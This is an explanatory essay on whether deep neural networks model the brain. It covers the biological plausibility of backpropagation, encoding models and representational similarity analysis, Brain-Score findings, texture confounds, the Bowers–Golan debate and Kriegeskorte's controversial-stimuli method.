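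Real neurons also respond somewhat differently each time the same stimulus appears, whereas a standard trained network always gives the same answer. This variability could be noise, or it could help the brain represent uncertainty. In 2016, McClure and Kriegeskorte explored the second possibility by randomly disrupting units or weights on repeated runs of a network and combining the answers. This made the network's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. Storrs and Kriegeskorte acknowledge poor estimates of confidence as one of the weaknesses of standard networks.

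### Is the learning biologically plausible?

The introductions seem to conflict on how far their models depart from biology. Kriegeskorte and Golan write that networks reach human-level performance in some domains while "relying exclusively on operations that are biologically plausible", and Storrs and Kriegeskorte make a similar claim in their abstract. But the Oxford article describes both weight sharing and the training process as implausible, and Storrs and Kriegeskorte note later in their chapter that backpropagation has traditionally been considered implausible too.

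The statements are compatible if "operations" covers only what a trained network does with an image. Neurons could plausibly compute weighted sums and rectify them, and each neuron in a map could hold its own copy of the same weights. But training a convolutional network updates all the copies together, and no known mechanism transfers a change at one synapse to thousands of others across the visual field. The primer doesn't say that "operations" excludes learning, so a newcomer could easily conclude that the learning is plausible too.

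Backpropagation poses a further problem. In the worked example of a chain with two weights, the error of 2 was multiplied by 3, the weight of the forward connection, as it passed back to the hidden unit. Synapses transmit in one direction, so a brain would need a separate backward connection that always had the same strength as the forward one. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, whose 2016 work Storrs and Kriegeskorte cite as a reason for optimism, found that the strengths need not match. With a backward weight of 1, the derivative for the first weight in the example would be 4 instead of 12, which is inaccurate but has the right sign. Even random backward weights can work, because the forward weights tend to align with them during training.

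Timing is another difficulty. An artificial network computes its output first and then sends the errors back, while a brain has no obvious pause between these steps. One hypothesis is that cortical neurons separate the two kinds of signal in space, receiving ordinary input near the cell body and teaching signals on distant branches called apical dendrites.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, tested this hypothesis in mice. They linked eight to ten neurons in each animal's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. Because the experimenters chose this rule, they knew how each of these neurons contributed to success, which nobody knows in natural behaviour.

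As the six mice learned the task, the researchers compared each neuron's dendritic signal with the level predicted from the signal near its cell body. The dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful neurons when the error was shrinking, and in the unhelpful ones when the error was growing. A single message broadcast to all neurons would have affected both groups alike. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and Mark Harnett, who led it, afterwards told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from such broadcasts works but is inefficient. When the team activated inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites, the neuron-specific signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

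This is strong evidence for individual teaching signals in the cortex, but much weaker evidence for backpropagation itself. Francioni and colleagues found that the signals followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation transmits the error itself. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, much like a network's output units, so the experiment did not show an error passing back through several layers. The inhibitory cells also reduced the neurons' activity more generally, so it is hard to attribute the failure to learn to the loss of the error signals alone. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the dendritic activity changes synapses or just contributes to moment-to-moment processing.

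Theorists have meanwhile shown how the missing steps could work. In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) built a model of several cortical areas in which some cells represent stimuli, others represent errors, and together they carry out backpropagation. The model makes it more plausible that a brain could use the algorithm, but only recordings can establish whether one does.

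Qianli Liao and colleagues propose a different standard in a study that Michalowski (2026) describes in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*. They argue that a plausible model must organise its own learning machinery as well as its connections, because no engineer installs a learning algorithm in a brain. They gave randomly connected units simple instructions about how and when connections should change, and the units formed a network that learned from data. The networks in the three introductions would not meet this standard even if neuroscientists found backpropagated errors throughout the cortex.

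### The limits of 2019

Storrs and Kriegeskorte also concede that the networks of their time were narrow. Supervised networks needed labels and a great many examples, while animals sometimes learn from a single example. Most networks handled one task and one kind of input, with exceptions such as a recurrent network that learned twenty simple laboratory tasks and developed clusters of units for their shared components. Reasoning was also fragile. One network correctly answered 95% of questions about the relations between objects in images, against about 93% for people, but a system that beat people at a video game could fail disastrously if its paddle moved by a few pixels. They thought that models built on symbols and probabilities came closer to human abilities in learning from single examples and generalising broadly, but were harder to relate to neurons.

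Engineers have since overcome most of these limits. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no labels. Storrs and Kriegeskorte had correctly predicted that networks would depend less on labelled data. A single general-purpose model now works with text and images and switches tasks on request. It can often pick up a new word or format from one example in its instructions. As Michalowski notes, AI systems also write computer code, which requires far more reasoning than answering questions about coloured shapes.

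Only some of this progress brings the models closer to brains. Learning without labels does. A language model can also learn from a single example, as people can, but only after training on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Toneva (2026) argues in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that greater ability also makes a model's resemblance to the brain harder to interpret. Models that have learned only from written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, because longer written words usually have more speech sounds. When Toneva and her colleagues disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict that activity. A model that represents almost everything about a text will contain many such accidental matches, and researchers caught this one only because they already knew the auditory cortex fairly well.

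Toneva concludes that neuroscientists should treat these systems as they treat mice or fruit flies, as complicated organisms to investigate rather than as finished theories. This position is more modest than that of 2019. A laboratory can retrain a network like AlexNet with different images or a different objective, but few could afford to retrain a leading language model, so in practice most laboratories cannot manipulate two or three of the four elements.

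Toneva's proposed remedy, "brain-tuning", also departs from the plan in the Oxford article. It further trains an existing model on brain recordings, for example from people listening to a story. There are still too few recordings to train a large model from scratch, but enough to adjust one that already works. The tuned language models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories better than before, and she reports that word length alone does not explain the improvement. However, the brain data are no longer purely a test, so a good match is informative only if it extends to people, stimuli and measurements that the tuning did not include.

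## What the match with brains and behaviour shows

Kriegeskorte and his co-authors wanted to use comparisons with brains and behaviour to decide which networks are good models. For brain activity, researchers mainly use encoding models and representational similarity analysis. Both methods can give a high score to a network that works quite differently from the brain.

### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

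A researcher fits an encoding model's weights by showing the subject and the network the same images. The responses to some of the images determine the weights for one neuron or one voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). The weights then stay fixed while the model predicts the responses to the remaining images.

Suppose the fit gives two units weights of 3 and −1. If a new image produces activities of 4 and 2 in these units, the predicted response is (3 × 4) − (1 × 2) = 10 spikes. The researcher then compares this prediction with the real response. Researchers usually score a model by how much of the explainable variance it predicts. This is the part of the variation in responses that recurs whenever the subject sees the same images, and they use it because no model can predict random noise.

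Representational similarity analysis compares pairs of stimuli instead. Suppose two neurons respond to a dog with 5 and 1 spikes, to a cat with 4 and 2, and to a chair with 1 and 5. A simple measure of dissimilarity adds up the differences, so the dog and the cat differ by 1 + 1 = 2. Doing this for every pair gives a dissimilarity matrix:

| | Dog | Cat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 8 |
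| Cat | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Chair | 8 | 6 | 0 |

A network layer with three units might respond to the same images of a dog, a cat and a chair with (2, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1). Its dissimilarities are 1 for dog and cat, 5 for dog and chair, and 4 for cat and chair. The last step is to correlate the brain's three values (2, 8, 6) with the network's (1, 5, 4). The correlation is 0.996, an almost perfect match, and calculating it does not require pairing neurons with units.

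But if the dog and the cat in the photographs happen to be brown and the chair is white, a network that responds only to colour could produce the same matrix. Real studies use many more images, which makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Does predicting the brain show a shared computation?

The early evidence came from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area of the primate brain important for recognising objects. In 2014 Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used representational similarity analysis to compare many models with IT responses in people and monkeys. A deep network trained on labelled photographs matched the IT responses best. In the same year, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that an encoding model based on a network trained to recognise objects explained about half the variance in the responses of monkey IT neurons. Networks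 that recognised objects better also tended to predict these responses better. This fitted the Oxford article's plan to train networks on tasks instead of brain data.

Kriegeskorte's later work made the match harder to interpret. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine convolutional networks with brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.24 million and 138 million parameters. Training on object recognition increased the explainable variance they accounted for by 57%. Reweighting each network's features to fit the brain data improved the match by another 124%, measured on images and people not used in the fitting. After both steps, all nine networks matched the brain data equally well.

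The benefit of training suggests that learned visual features matter. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the structure the networks share, a deep hierarchy of filters that each cover a small region, seems to matter more than their differences. But this test also can't distinguish an 8-layer network from a 201-layer one. The fitting may be partly responsible, since Doerig and colleagues warn that flexible fitting can hide real differences between candidate models. The networks may also be hard to distinguish because they learn much the same things. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity and found some that recur across networks with very different designs and tasks.

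The link between recognition and brain prediction has since reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) analysed results from Brain-Score, an online ranking that tests networks against neural and behavioural data. Networks improved as models of IT until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT less well. In a comparison of several hundred networks, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

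To find out why, Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of images they considered important for recognition. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other information, such as background textures. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks became better at predicting IT. This experiment is more informative than the trend, because the researchers changed what the networks relied on and observed the effect. It also suggests that the problem lies in how engineers train networks, and that networks in general could still be good models. Still, the reversal weakens the assumption that a difficult task has few solutions, because a network can apparently keep improving on ImageNet while moving away from the brain's solution.

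Texture may account for part of the match that remains. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the networks' success at predicting human visual responses to texture, not to the overall form of objects. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues had tested a similar idea in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024), using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their 57 participants saw photographs, cut-out objects, and scrambled images that kept a photograph's textures but contained no recognisable object. Network features computed from the scrambled images predicted responses to the original photographs almost as well as features computed from the photographs did.

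Most of this match evidently did not depend on recognisable objects. But the researchers made the scrambled images with another convolutional network, so the images may preserve exactly the information that such networks extract. EEG also blends activity from large areas of cortex, so the result may not hold for IT. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* proposes instead that the EEG signals mainly reflect how the brain separates a scene into its parts. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues found no connection between how well a network models the visual system and how human-like its representation of textures is. If texture explains the match, researchers still have to establish which texture information brains and networks share.

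An experiment described in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that a good score can mislead. Marin Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that indicated the object's category. The network learned to classify the images by the patch. The researchers then chose the positions to mirror the dissimilarities in monkey IT. In the example above, they would place the patch for cats close to the one for dogs and far from the one for chairs. With suitable positions, the network matched IT as well as networks that had learned from ordinary photographs.

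Nobody thinks the standard networks contain a trick this crude. The experiment shows only that a similar dissimilarity matrix does not establish a similar computation. Bowers and colleagues also point out that some of the claims rested on little data. In 2022, Brain-Score's tests of IT used five studies with a total of three monkeys and two very similar sets of images.

### Failures of behaviour and the case for controlled experiments

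The introductions report that networks coped worse than people with noisy images, made different errors on individual images, and could be badly wrong about adversarial images, which contain changes too small for people to notice that completely change the network's answer. Tiny changes can have a large effect because a network adds up so many inputs. If one unit had weights of 1 or −1 from all 154,587 numbers in AlexNet's input, changing each number by 0.01 in the right direction would shift the unit's preactivation by about 1,546. According to Doerig and colleagues, an influential view is that networks rely on real and useful patterns in their training images that people can't see.

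Comparing errors on individual images requires a correction for chance. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90% of images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 85%, their agreement exceeds chance by 3 of a possible 18 percentage points, which gives an error consistency of about 0.17. Bowers and colleagues report the same value for the ten highest-ranked networks on Brain-Score, tested on images that kept the edges of objects but not their texture. Networks trained on far larger image collections had higher consistency overall, but it was still well below that of people.

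Bowers and colleagues think that the field relies on the wrong kind of test. Brain-Score and similar benchmarks measure how well a network predicts responses to images that differ in many ways at once, so a good score doesn't show which property of the images produced it. A controlled experiment changes one property at a time. For instance, an image can combine the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant. People call it a cat, whereas many networks trained on ImageNet classify it as an elephant. An ordinary photograph of a cat wouldn't expose this difference, because its shape and texture both match a cat.

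Benchmarks can hide such differences even when the data come from controlled experiments. One Brain-Score study compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape, but the benchmark averaged the results over all conditions. Bowers and colleagues also object that the emphasis on photographs excludes older psychological models. JIM, a 1992 network that represents objects as parts in particular spatial relations, can't process photographs, so it can't be scored. Yet it accounts for people's sensitivity to how parts are arranged, which standard networks tend to lack.

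This is a strong argument about what high scores can establish, but it doesn't follow that a model of a few laboratory findings is better than one that can recognise a dog in a photograph. A complete theory of vision would need to account for the laboratory findings and also be able to recognise objects in photographs.

### Can a modelling language be refuted?

Golan, Taylor and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann, answered this criticism in a commentary, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*. They agree that current networks fail to explain many psychological findings, but argue that each failure counts only against a particular network. Recurrent networks are universal approximators, so they can in principle implement any mechanism the brain might use. The group therefore regards networks as a language for stating hypotheses. They also reject the choice between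 benchmarks and controlled experiments, since a good model should explain the results of both. They still consider networks the best current models, because no others perform visual tasks at a human level and make predictions for any image.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks, and had listed improving them as one of four approaches worth pursuing. They consider the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". They think a model should be judged by whether it explains findings, and that even a perfect prediction explains nothing if nobody knows what produced it. They also doubt that the field learns from failure as readily as Golan and colleagues suggest, because reviewers and editors often reject papers that report a failure without offering a fix.

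Golan and colleagues are right that nobody can refute a language. A false theory written in English is no evidence against English. But if failures count only against particular networks, supporters can't count successes as evidence for neural networks in general. Universality doesn't help either, since a language that can express every possible mechanism would be just as suitable if the brain worked in a completely different way.

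Doerig and colleagues therefore propose another standard, from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A research programme has a core of assumptions that its members don't test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they do test and revise. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, for example, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. By this standard, a programme is doing well if it keeps producing new, correct predictions, and degenerating if its members only make excuses for failed ones. Here the core is the belief that networks are a suitable language for theories of the brain, and the belt consists of claims about particular networks and ways of training them.

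By this standard, they consider the programme highly progressive. Recurrence helped networks capture the timing of neural responses, and networks that learned without labels matched brain data as well as supervised ones. Researchers have also used networks to make predictions about neurons. Images designed with networks drove neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, more strongly than any natural image the researchers tested. A map of objects derived from a network correctly predicted what neurons in a previously uncharacterised part of IT respond to.

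These predictions are better evidence of progress than the repairs. A researcher can make a network resist adversarial images by including such images in its training, but Doerig and colleagues call this a questionable strategy for modelling people. Lakatos's standard gives no clear point at which to abandon a programme, and the people applying it here work in the programme they are judging. The standard is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but it is too loose to settle whether brains compute as networks do.

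Bowers sees little change in how the field tests its models. In a comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a January 2026 post on the Error Statistics blog, he welcomed a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail. But he also described Centaur, a language model that had predicted behaviour better than established cognitive models in 159 of 160 psychology experiments. When he and his colleagues changed the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. *Nature*, which had published the model, rejected their commentary. The example supports his main point, since a model that predicts existing data very well can still behave nothing like a person when an experimenter changes the task.

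### Making the models disagree

Kriegeskorte's recent work addresses part of this problem with controversial stimuli, which experimenters design or choose so that competing models make different predictions about them. If several models predict the same responses to ordinary images, testing them on additional ordinary images won't distinguish them.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tested this approach with handwritten digits in 2020. They used optimisation to create images that one model confidently classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7, while each model gave the other's answer a probability near zero. They did this for every pair of models and every pair of digits. Ten digits form 45 pairs, and each can be assigned to two models in either order, so each pair of models allows up to 90 such images. People then looked at the images and reported which digits they saw.

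The experiment compared two theories of recognition. A discriminative model learns only what separates the categories, such as the sharp angle that distinguishes a 7 from a 3. A generative model also learns what each digit can look like as a whole, including variations in its curves and line thickness. The two usually give the same answer for a neatly written 7, but a discriminative model may also classify a meaningless pattern as a 7 if it contains a sharp angle. A generative model can reject that pattern because the rest of the image doesn't look like a 7.

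The results favoured the generative approach. In a 2026 interview with the Zuckerman Institute, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte said that "purely discriminative neural models could not explain the human judgments". He now thinks vision combines a fast discriminative guess with generative computations, which let people learn more from less sensory data.

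The evidence for this combination is suggestive but limited. The networks tested can differ in more ways than whether they are generative, so another difference might explain part of the result. The digits were also much simpler than natural scenes, and the judgements alone don't show how neurons carry out the computation.

In August 2026 Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte published a review of such methods in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *Making Models Disagree to Learn How Brains Compute* (2026), the review connects these methods to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which selects the experiments expected to be most informative. Suppose model A predicts that 90% of people will see a 3 in an image and 10% will see a 7, while model B predicts the reverse. One person who sees a 3 multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and three people who independently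 see a 3 multiply them by 729. If both models predict that 99% of people will recognise an ordinary 3, the same three answers don't change the odds.

Controversial stimuli meet Bowers's demand for tests that a model can easily fail, but they are not controlled experiments in his sense. An image that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 may differ from a normal digit in hundreds of pixels. People's answers show which network predicts them better, but not which property of the image matters. Researchers would still need to vary shape, texture or the arrangement of parts separately to find that out.

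The method also compares only existing models. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and both may be, for instance when people see no digit in an image that one model classifies as a 3 and the other as a 7. Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong". He isn't discouraged, because some models are clearly less wrong than others, which helps researchers choose which theories to develop next.
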